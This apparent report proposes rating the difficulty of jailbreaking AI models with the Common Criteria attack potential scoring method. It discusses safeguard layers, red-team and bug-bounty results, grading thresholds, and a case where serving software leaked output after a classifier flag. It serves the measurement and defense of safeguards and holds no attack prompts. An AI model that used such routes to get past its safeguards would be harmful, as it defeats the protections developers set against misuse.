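# Rating jailbreak difficulty with the Common Criteria attack potential method

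## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. It includes a method for scoring attack potential, which is the effort an attack takes, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. Companies that run AI models have a similar measurement problem with jailbreaks, which are ways to get help from a model that the company means to withhold. Some jailbreaks are easy to find and others take skilled people a lot of work, but the figures researchers usually publish do not show this difference well.

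### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests. Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that check the user's messages or the model's answers and block those that look harmful. Account monitoring is slower. Staff or software look for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Access rules reserve a capable model, or some of its functions, for customers whose identity the developer has checked. A company can combine all of these, so that a user who gets around the model's refusal must still get the answer past a classifier and keep the account open long enough to use it.

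A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, jailbreaks work through natural language rather than conventional software vulnerabilities, so they apply to a broad range of deployed systems. Developers therefore cannot fix a jailbreak by patching a single faulty line of code.

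A narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one request or a few closely related ones, and the attacker must do fresh work for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests to a given model, though it may not work on another company's model. Suppose, for illustration, that someone needs answers to forty questions that the model refuses, and that each takes three hours to unlock separately. Narrow jailbreaks would take 120 hours in total. A universal jailbreak that takes 60 hours to find would halve that time, and using it on another question or giving it to a friend would take almost no extra work. Any measure of jailbreak difficulty therefore has to specify which kind it covers.

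### Failure rates and persistent attackers

Researchers usually report how well safeguards hold up as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that get a harmful answer. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark introduced a "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's safety on plain prompts with its safety under jailbreak attack. Version 1.0, from October 2026, aims to provide a complete test procedure that others can reproduce. Such figures help researchers compare two models or check whether an update made a model worse, but studies that use the same data often judge success differently and so report different rates.

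A larger problem is that a success rate measured on a fixed set of prompts doesn't account for an attacker who chooses the inputs and keeps trying. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about one half after 69 attempts and 63 per cent after 100. Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from refusals and can reuse prompts that work. But they can do worse if attempts are hard to repeat. For example, if the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, 69 attempts need seven accounts, and if each account requires a checked identity, most people will give up. The same one per cent success rate can therefore describe a weak safeguard or a strong one, depending on how hard each attempt is to make.

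Security evaluators routinely deal with deliberate attackers, and they report the effort that a successful attack needs. Could they rate jailbreaks in the same way? And could that rating replace a single failure probability, which safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand, as the measure of a safeguard? The answers depend on how the Common Criteria standard works.

### How Common Criteria works

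Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the Common Criteria as the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, and notes that its certificates control what government, defence and regulated industries may buy. By March 2021, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), 31 governmental organisations belonged to the arrangement under which members recognise each other's certificates. Seventeen issued certificates and the other 14 only accepted them.

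The standard replaced separate Canadian, American and European criteria so that vendors would no longer need a different evaluation for each market. Its 2022 version, CC:2022, was the first major revision since 2017 and shares its content with the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. The companion Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), which shares its content with ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the evaluator's work step by step and contains the attack potential method. ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 18045 in May, but the definitions and levels below come from the 2022 text, which anyone can download from the Common Criteria portal.

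Every evaluation has a target of evaluation, which is a specific version and configuration of a product or of part of one. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) gives the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip as an example of a partial target, and adds that nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the entire product. Everything outside the target belongs to the "operational environment", which evaluators assume to be correct and do not check. If the target for an AI service contains only the model and its refusal training, evaluators therefore assume that the classifiers and account monitoring work correctly.

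The vendor describes the target in a document called the security target, which lists the assets to protect, the threats to them, the assumptions about the environment and two sorts of requirement. Functional requirements specify what the product must do. Assurance requirements specify the evidence the developer must supply and the checks the evaluator must make. A group of customers can also write a Protection Profile, which states the security needs for a whole type of product, and vendors can write security targets that conform to it. The product passes or fails against its security target, and the vendor may have left threats out of that document, so a buyer has to read it to know what a pass covers.

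Different parties evaluate and certify a product. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor writes the security target, gathers evidence that the product meets it, and submits both to a testing laboratory. The laboratory, a private company, compares the evidence with the claims, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. It then sends its verdict and reasons to an evaluation authority, which runs the scheme and monitors the quality of the laboratories' work. Certification is a further step that is, strictly speaking, outside the standard. A certifier can inspect the laboratory's results and issue a certificate, which makes judgements more consistent across laboratories.

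A certificate can also become outdated. According to Common Criteria Part 1, people will probably discover unknown errors or vulnerabilities once a product is in use. The developer can then fix the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the new weakness, but after either change the old results may no longer hold without a re-evaluation.

### Assurance level and attack potential

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) tends to be the best-known part of Common Criteria because vendors advertise it. It indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, but people often take a high level to mean that the product is hard to break.

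Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each a package of assurance requirements. At EAL1 the laboratory can work without the developer's help. It tests the product against its specification, studies the manuals and searches public sources for known weaknesses. At EAL4 the developer must hand over a full description of the interfaces, a modular design and the implementation, which for software means source code. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line. From EAL5 upwards the developer has to plan for the evaluation from the start and describe the design in a semi-formal notation.

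Part 1 of the Common Criteria defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability in a target of evaluation". The effort depends on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and on features of the vulnerability, such as how long the window of opportunity stays open. Evaluators assign points for five factors and convert the points into a rating of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

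The two scales meet in one assurance requirement, vulnerability analysis, which has the code AVA_VAN and comes in five levels. Each level names the attacker that the product must resist. Every EAL includes one of them:

| Assurance level | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic, tested on weaknesses found in public sources |
| EAL2 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
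| EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, gets a more thorough examination against the same attacker. The attacker can also change while the level stays put. The rules let a vendor "augment" a package by swapping in a stronger requirement from the same family, so a product can keep the rest of EAL4 and replace AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5. It will then have to withstand a High attacker, and the headline will still read EAL4 with a plus sign. (The rules do not allow the opposite, an EAL with a requirement taken out.)

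An AI company could therefore document its training, testing and release process thoroughly and still ship a model that a novice can jailbreak in ten minutes. The documentation would raise the assurance but not the attack potential required to jailbreak the model, which is the scale that matters for rating a jailbreak.

The standard also lets a product pass with residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that nobody can exploit in the product's expected environment but that an attacker with more attack potential than the vendor planned for could use. This suits language models fairly well. Few people would believe a claim that a model has no jailbreaks, but a laboratory could test a claim that every jailbreak found so far requires more than Basic attack potential.

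### Whether a published rating exists

Web and preprint searches up to December 2026 found no attack potential rating of a language model's safeguards by a Common Criteria body, a laboratory or a research paper. One may exist in the national schemes' lists of certified products or in the car industry's work on rating attacks, which the searches did not cover. For now, applying the method to jailbreaks means combining the published method with published jailbreak tests, and no certifier has endorsed the resulting scores.

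The nearest precedent is ISO/IEC 25959, a project to produce an attack potential table for deep-learning systems that recognise faces, road signs or weapons in pictures. The British Standards Institution's notice of the proposal, *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, describes a practical problem for laboratories. Evaluators must search public sources for possible weaknesses, and between 2022 and 2024 researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title and 57 with "buffer overflow". A rating would let a laboratory set aside attacks that require more than the expected attacker can manage.

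The proposers think that the general table in ISO/IEC 18045 cannot rate attacks on deep learning without changes or extra guidance. They want to restate its factors in the field's own terms: whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much computing time the attack uses, how many queries it sends, and how noticeable the altered image is. Smart card makers already have such adjusted tables. Queries and computing time apply easily enough to jailbreaks, but noticeability applies less well because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user and has no human onlooker to fool, though they may have to get past a classifier.

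The work is at an early stage. The project won approval in 2025 with the support of eight national standards bodies, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, will add notes on AI to Common Criteria and its methodology. ISO lists both projects as under development. In a March 2026 statement, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) named nine technical communities that write requirements for product types, from biometrics to USB devices. None of them deals with AI, which appears only as a possible subject for a new community.

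The ICCC presentation *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) argues that Common Criteria assumes a product that gives the same output for the same input, and that the randomness of language models makes the traditional methods difficult, if not impossible, to apply. Its abstract directs this objection at the requirements on development and functional testing. Vulnerability analysis seems less affected, because a laboratory can record how long a team took to break a model even if the successful prompt works only three times in ten. The laboratory must still decide how many successes count as a break.

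More basically, it is unclear what a jailbreak violates. Common Criteria deals mainly with unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of use of an asset, and its introduction cautions that evaluating irrelevant properties or unsuitable products can give meaningless results. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a paying customer entitled to use it, and obtains help with a harmful task, some of which may already be available in a library. The standard is flexible enough for an evaluator to treat that help as the protected asset, but a score for obtaining it would be meaningless unless the security target specified which help the safeguards must withhold, and from whom.

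## How ISO/IEC 18045 calculates attack potential

Once a vendor has specified what a product must protect, and from whom, evaluators can score attacks against it. Annex B of the Common Criteria methodology (CEM) lists the points for each of the five factors and includes a table that converts the total into a rating. *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), from CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, corrects some cross-references in Annex B but does not change the 2022 points or table.

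### What the evaluator measures

Attack potential covers the effort of creating an attack and showing that it works on the product, including building any test equipment. If an experiment only partly succeeds, the evaluator also has to count the effort of completing the attack. In Annex B's example, an experiment reveals a few bits of a secret key, and the evaluator has to work out how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by measuring some bits directly and trying every possible value for the others.

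The evaluator can often stop before completing an attack if it clearly reaches something the product should protect and a real attacker could finish it. Sometimes the only convincing proof is to carry out the whole attack and rate the resources it used. The work should also produce a script, a step-by-step description that lets someone repeat the attack on another copy of the product. Evaluators often estimate the resources needed to repeat the attack instead of repeating it, and record the estimate and their reasons in the evaluation report.

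The CEM does not limit the method of attack, and it covers mechanisms that depend on chance, such as a password an attacker might guess. It therefore also covers jailbreaks that work only some of the time.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to notice that a weakness may exist, develop a way to attack it and carry out the attack.

Expertise means general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and protocols, the classic attacks and the techniques for devising new ones. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. The "multiple experts" level applies only when separate steps of an attack need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as hardware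 manipulation and cryptography.

Knowledge of the target is what the attacker must know about this particular product. Public information is available to anyone, for example on the internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and confines critical information to a few individuals. If an attack needs several kinds of information, only the most closely guarded kind counts. The score depends on how well the developer actually guards the information, so a detailed design document might score 0 for an open-source product and 7 for a closed one.

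Window of opportunity concerns access to the product. Some attacks need long access, which raises the risk of detection, while others take months of preparation but only a few minutes with the product. Access is unlimited if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies of the product. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. The number of copies matters most for hardware, because an attack on a chip may destroy it.

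The lowest level of opportunity, "none", has no point value because it means the attack cannot happen in the product's expected environment. For example, an attack that takes two weeks is useless against a key its owner changes every week. Regular patrols could also rule out an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks in a building. Evaluators cannot use the patrol argument for a product that attackers can reach over a network.

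Equipment is the hardware and software an attack requires. Standard equipment is readily available and includes simple attack scripts, free downloads and tools that come with the product. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. Annex B's examples are power analysis tools, hundreds of PCs linked over the internet and more extensive attack programs. Bespoke equipment is either very expensive, under controlled distribution or made specially for the purpose. "Multiple bespoke" applies when separate steps need different types of bespoke equipment.

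| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to 1 day; 1 for up to 1 week; 2 for up to 2 weeks; 4 for up to 1 month; 7 for up to 2 months; 10 for up to 3; 13 for up to 4; 15 for up to 5; 17 for up to 6; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
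| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Evaluators may choose a value between two levels when an attack falls near a boundary. If an attack uses up twenty copies of a product, the evaluator can give it 2 or 3 points for opportunity instead of 1 or 4. Two evaluators can therefore follow the rules correctly and still reach slightly different totals for the same attack.

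### Substitution and motivation

The factors are not independent, because attackers can often substitute one for another. For example, expertise or better equipment can save time. Since the evaluator is looking for the minimum attack potential that an attack requires, the score should come from the combination with the lowest total.

Suppose an expert could break a product in three days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. That scores 6 for expertise and 1 for time, a total of 7. A proficient attacker might need three weeks, which also totals 7, with 3 for expertise and 4 for time. If a layman could do it in five months, that route would score 15. The attack is rated 7 because that is the lowest score of any route, regardless of how many attackers are laymen.

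Expertise and equipment also tend to go together, since an unskilled attacker usually can't do much with a sophisticated tool. Annex B notes an exception for tools that others have built and given away, which can let people with little skill carry out attacks that once needed an expert.

The table leaves out motivation, although the CEM describes attack potential as a function of "expertise, resources and motivation". Annex B explains the omission by separating three meanings of the word. The first is how likely an attack is, but motivation is hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes. The second is the value of the asset, which depends largely on who is valuing it. The third is how much skill and money an attacker is willing to spend. The other factors already cover skill and money, so giving points for motivation would probably count them twice.

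Motivation matters before a laboratory scores an attack. A vendor who expects determined attackers has a reason to seek an evaluation and to claim a higher level of resistance. A Protection Profile may also quantify motivation in its description of the attacker, if enough is known about the product's intended setting.

### How the points decide a pass or a fail

The evaluator first lists the ways someone might attack the product in its expected environment. The evaluator then calculates a theoretical score for each attack scenario and runs penetration tests where needed to confirm or refute the analysis. In the next table, the evaluator looks up only the attacks that broke the product's security requirements. The table shows the highest claim a product can still support after an attack with a given score succeeds.

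| Score of a successful attack | Rating | Vulnerability analysis levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | All five |

One successful attack with too low a score is enough to fail the product. Annex B gives the example of a vendor that claims AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, and a laboratory that breaks the product with an attack worth 21 points. That score rates the attack High, and AVA_VAN.5 requires the product to resist attackers with High attack potential, so the product fails the vulnerability assessment. It has shown resistance only to attackers with Moderate attack potential, which would have been enough for AVA_VAN.4.

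An attack's rating and a product's resistance are therefore one step apart and easy to confuse. A product resists Basic attackers if every successful attack on it scores at least 10, and it resists High attackers if every successful attack scores at least 25. The highest possible total is 57, so more than half the scale lies in the top band, where the standard has no further levels.

Vendors also use these tables to choose which AVA_VAN level to claim. The writer of a security target scores each attack that the product must withstand, and the highest score sets the minimum level. If the hardest of those attacks rates Moderate, the writer can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. During the evaluation, however, the easiest successful attack decides the verdict.

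Evaluators can skip the calculation when an attack is clearly within or clearly beyond the expected attacker's reach, unless they determine that the weakness is exploitable. They also don't have to look for very difficult attacks. CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2020), guidance from the Swedish certification body, requires them to report residual vulnerabilities only in the band just above the expected attacker's. At AVA_VAN.2, which covers Basic attackers, that band is Enhanced-Basic, so a report may list no Moderate attacks simply because nobody looked for them.

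CSEC also wants evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days pass between the assessment and the final report. The CCMB corrections add that this search must consider third-party components in the product. For a chatbot built on another company's model, the search would presumably have to include that model and the jailbreaks published for it.

The total can mislead when an attack combines several weaknesses. Each may look hard to exploit, but one may make another easier, and Annex B cautions that the combination may justify a lower rating than any one would receive alone.

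A larger limitation is that the score depends on the attacks the laboratory has found. If the laboratory misses an easier attack, the product is rated as more resistant than it is. In the slides *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, the evaluator Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that this happens because laboratories have limited resources, while outside attackers have experts and no such limits. He thought the problem was worst for products in public use, where attackers have free access to the product and knowledge of it. Public chatbots fit that description fairly closely.

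### The PIN example

Annex B ends with a worked example in which a system protects its terminals with a PIN of four to six digits. Users choose their own PINs but may not repeat a digit or use a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Nobody controls who can walk up to a terminal or how long they stay there.

The calculation assumes the worst case, that the user picks only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to choose four different digits in order. Removing the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong entry, but it resets its count of wrong entries after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock, or one guess a minute. On average the attacker finds the right PIN about halfway through the list, after 2,513 guesses or about 42 hours.

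Annex B gives this attack a total of 1, on the basis that a layman could do it within days, given easy access, with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product. By the points table, the total should be 2, because an attack that takes more than a day and up to a week scores 1 for time, and easy access adds another point. But 42 hours is too long for easy access, which means less than a day. If the attacker has to stand at the terminal throughout, access is moderate and the total is 5. The published total of 1 is correct only if access is unlimited, which could be argued, since nobody watches the terminals.

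The text also treats a score of 1 as below Basic and therefore unrated, although the table starts Basic at 0. Neither slip changes the outcome, because any successful attack that scores less than 10 fails the product at every level.

With longer PINs, the access level would decide the result. If the system required six digits and kept its other rules, there would be 151,190 possible PINs, and an average search would take about 52 days, which scores 7 for time. If the evaluator assumes unlimited access, the total stays at 7 and the product fails every level. If the evaluator assumes that the attacker needs those 52 days at a terminal and risks discovery, access is rated difficult, the total is 17 and the product can pass up to AVA_VAN.3.

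The rating in the example also depends on how likely success must be, which Annex B does not specify. An attacker who gives up after one day has made 1,440 guesses, which scores 0 for time, and has a 29 per cent chance of having found the PIN. It is unclear whether the evaluator should rate this attack or the 42-hour one. Annex B's basic model excludes attacks that rely on "unlikely chance occurrences", but an evaluator may cite them as grounds for a different rating. A 29 per cent chance is not very unlikely, and it might be enough for an attacker targeting several PINs.

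### The objection to adding ranks

The levels of each factor are ranked. An expert knows more than a proficient person, and bespoke equipment is harder to get than specialised equipment. But a ranking does not show how large the gaps between the levels are, and adding the points makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of effort in every row of the table.

The table in effect sets exchange rates between the factors. Specialised equipment scores 4, the same as a month of work. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, which is between the values for one month and two months. These rates may be reasonable, but Annex B gives no evidence for them. The values for time are also uneven. Going from one day to one month, a thirtyfold increase, adds 4 points, while going from one month to six months adds 13.

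The choice of numbers can change which of two attacks counts as harder. If an expert breaks a product in a day with public information and standard equipment, but uses up a hundred copies of it, the attack scores 6 + 10 = 16, or Moderate. If a proficient attacker breaks another product in two weeks with restricted information, specialised equipment and easy access, the attack scores 3 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 13, or Enhanced-Basic. If the levels of each factor were instead numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which preserves their order, the expert's attack would score 5 and the proficient attacker's would score 6. If the levels only express an order, there is no reason to prefer the CEM's numbers to these, and so no fact about which attack is harder.

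*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a study of how the car industry rates physical attacks on vehicle electronics, compares two attack paths factor by factor, without adding up points. One path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more on any of the five factors. An attacker would then have no reason to take the harder path, whatever points the table assigns. However, many pairs of attacks can't be ranked this way. The expert's attack above needs less time, less inside knowledge and simpler equipment than the proficient attacker's, but more expertise and more copies, so neither dominates.

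Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, a framework for measuring the risk of attacks on neural networks, recorded the attacker's knowledge, computing resources and attack time as separate indicators, and measured the damage to the model's accuracy separately from the effort. They concluded, according to Breier and Hou, that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. Using separate indicators avoids the arithmetic problem but gives the laboratory no rule for passing or failing a product.

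Practitioners have also found that people fill in the table differently. Car makers use a version of it from the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a parts supplier's first months with that standard and reports limits to how realistic and consistent the ratings were. According to Breier and Hou, the supplier's team said analysts differed most in how they understood window of opportunity.

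Breier and Hou's figures show how much that factor can change the score. They scored an attack that disturbs a car computer with electromagnetic pulses while it checks its software, assuming the attacker is repeating a known procedure. The same technique on the same chip scores 11 if the attacker owns the car, 15 for a workshop, and 21 for a stranger who would have to remove the part and put it back unnoticed. In the car industry's scheme, those totals correspond to high, medium and low feasibility.

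According to the CEM, the values in its tables are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of technology and its environment, with guidance from the evaluation authority. The authority can also prescribe a different method.

Several fields have made such changes. Breier and Hou note that smart card evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020), which rates attacks on equipment that uses quantum physics to share encryption keys, drops elapsed time and keeps the other four factors. The car industry's table has five levels for time instead of the CEM's ten, with a single score for anything between one and six months. An attack that takes five weeks therefore scores 17 for time under the car table and 7 under the CEM.

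A committee can make the numbers fit a technology better by adjusting them, for example by raising the score for specialised equipment from 4 to 5. This doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show that equipment and weeks of work belong on one scale. Totals from the two versions of the table are also not comparable, even if both use the same names for the bands.

The objection seems less serious for certification than for finer comparisons. A certification scheme needs a rule that sorts attacks into a few broad classes, and a convention can do that if laboratories apply it in the same way. A sum is a poor basis for claiming that an attack worth 16 points is twice as hard as one worth 8, or that a product improved when its easiest attack went from 13 to 14. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the level chosen for each factor next to the total. CSEC's note does not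 cover this, but the CEM's reporting rules already require the evaluator to give the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit each weakness, along with the points. A reader who disagrees about the window of opportunity can then change that one entry and recalculate the total.

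## Defining the target and the five factors for a jailbreak

Before scoring a jailbreak, an evaluator has to decide what is under attack, which requests the safeguards must block, and what result counts as a break. Published tests differ on all three, and the differences sometimes determine whether a system counts as broken.

### Choosing the target

The natural target is the whole service as a customer uses it, because the attacker has to get past all of it. Anthropic lists four layers of protection for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. If the target left out the classifiers, the score would not measure how hard they are to get past. A working draft from CEN, the European standards committee, sets a precedent for stating what the target includes. It covers systems that detect fake video fed into face recognition, and it allows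 a laboratory to evaluate either the detector alone or the full system, as long as the report specifies which.

Defining the target narrowly, for example as the classifier alone, can hide faults in the rest of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from a test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to break a model guarded by classifiers. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the serving software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the flag.

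The evaluator also has to specify the model's settings. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared flagship models from four companies for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They recorded each model's version and its reasoning level, which is how much the model deliberates before it answers. They mostly chose high levels, because extra deliberation generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, though they first screened the two most robust models at a medium level. High levels are a fair choice for showing that a model is weak, but not for showing that it is strong, since an attacker who can pick a lower level will do so. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which cover face and fingerprint recognition, sensibly require the laboratory to test every configuration if a product has several for different environments.

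Scores also don't carry over between versions. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four categories, the newer model had about as many or more. A hosted service can also change without a new version number. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback, and it can adjust how many harmless-looking requests the classifiers block as a precaution. A score for a hosted service therefore needs a date as well as a version.

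A company may sell the same model through a chat application, a programming interface and a programme for approved customers, with different safeguards on each. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, interfaces that lack some safeguards, or that let customers train the model further, may introduce weaknesses. The simplest approach is to treat each route as a separate target.

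### Choosing the requests to block

The same model can be hard to jailbreak for one kind of request and easy for another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A likely reason, according to the UK institute, is that a company may build extra monitoring for a single category, and that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without hindering honest customers. An evaluator should therefore score each category separately, because a single score for the model would just be the score of its weakest category.

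Within a category, the developer must specify which answers it wants to withhold. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It wants to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that security professionals also need, such as developing exploits. It blocks many low-risk requests only as a margin of safety, and it wants to allow benign requests. A user who gets a low-risk question past the classifier has obtained nothing that Anthropic wanted to withhold. Under Common Criteria this wouldn't count as a break, because the security target would not list that answer as something to protect.

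One item in Anthropic's high-risk group is harder to define as a target. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so the set of vulnerabilities the safeguards must cover shrinks whenever a competitor releases a better model. An evaluator would have to name the comparison models and the date.

Test questions also need to be chosen carefully. Timm and colleagues wrote 180 technical requests for information that is harmful in itself. They left out requests that would be ordinary without the stated purpose, such as a question about buying a gun that mentions a planned shooting. Two specialists reviewed each request and partly disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives, where legitimate work often overlaps with misuse. When tested without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of the requests.

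That last check matters more for an attack potential score than for a success rate. The UK institute has found that some systems answer some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. One such request among a hundred adds a percentage point to a success rate. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the verdict depends on the easiest successful attack, so if a single answer counted as a break, that one request would fail the whole product with a score of 0.

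### Choosing what counts as a break

Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert carrying out a complex scientific process needs a model's answers to be reliable, because the person can't check them, to cover the great majority of the steps, and to be detailed and specific. They define a universal jailbreak by these three requirements, which is the right criterion for harms that take many steps. It fits less well where one answer could do the damage, such as a working attack on widely used software.

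Even researchers who agree on this idea set different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions and required at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. No report answered all ten at that level. When they required detail similar to an unrestricted model's, nobody answered more than six. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one category.

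*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the threshold for success can matter. Graders scored answers to eight questions against a rubric, a checklist of the details that a useful answer would contain. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the unprotected model's rubric score, and as universal if it answered all eight. Bounty hunters found five high-risk vulnerabilities in one version of the safeguards but no universal jailbreak.

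A rubric shows whether an answer contains the expected details, but not whether the jailbreak has made the model worse at its work. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. The loss is smaller on newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model working at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7 per cent. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on tasks that needed recall.

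These results mean that an evaluator can't assume a fixed loss and subtract it, but they also suggest a way to measure the loss. Zhu and colleagues put each question to the jailbroken model in ten ways and kept the best result, as an attacker would. An outside laboratory can rarely get the unprotected version of a commercial model, so it would need the developer's help or, as the UK institute does, a comparison with a similarly capable model that has no safeguards.

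Grading errors can also distort the rating. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 attempts. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. The misses are more serious for attack potential, because if the graders overlook the easiest attack, the evaluator will base the score on a harder one and overrate the safeguard. People should check any low-effort attacks that the graders marked as near misses before the evaluator records a score.

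Finally, the evaluator has to decide how often a jailbreak must work. The CEN draft counts an attack on a face-recognition system as identified after it succeeds once, and as exploitable after the evaluator reproduces it at least once. Language models answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator also has to limit the number of tries, because two successes might take two tries or two hundred.

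A reasonable default would be to define a break as a single jailbreak that gets answers to at least three quarters of a fixed list of requests in a category, with at most five tries per request and each answer earning at least half of the unprotected model's rubric score. Where a single answer could cause serious harm, the evaluator also separately scores the easiest attack that gets one. The thresholds for breadth and detail follow published tests. The limit of five tries is arbitrary, so a laboratory should publish how many tries each answer took.

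### Time

Anchors are short descriptions that an evaluator uses to choose a level. The anchors below are a proposal for jailbreaks, and no standards body, laboratory or AI company has adopted them. The points are the same as in the 2022 table, and only the descriptions differ.

Time could mean hours of human work, calendar days or hours of computing. The Common Criteria table uses days, weeks and months, which suggests calendar time. But several proficient people still count only as proficient, so a large team could lower its time score without raising its expertise score. Forty people who each worked for one day would score 0 for time, despite putting in 320 hours. Counting person-hours, at eight hours to the working day, gives the same effort 7 points however many people share it. This departs from a literal reading of "elapsed time", but it suits red-team results, which are usually reported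 in hours.

The time scale is coarse at the lower end. The UK red team needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later, but both times fall within the first working day, which scores 0.

Computing time is harder to count, because an attacker can usually buy more of it. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average of three minutes and ten seconds for each automated attack, most of it spent waiting for a helper model on a single graphics card. A thousand such attacks in a row would take about 53 hours, and ten machines would cut that to a little over five. It seems best to count only the time the attacker would still spend waiting after running as many attacks in parallel as the accounts and equipment in the rest of the score allow.

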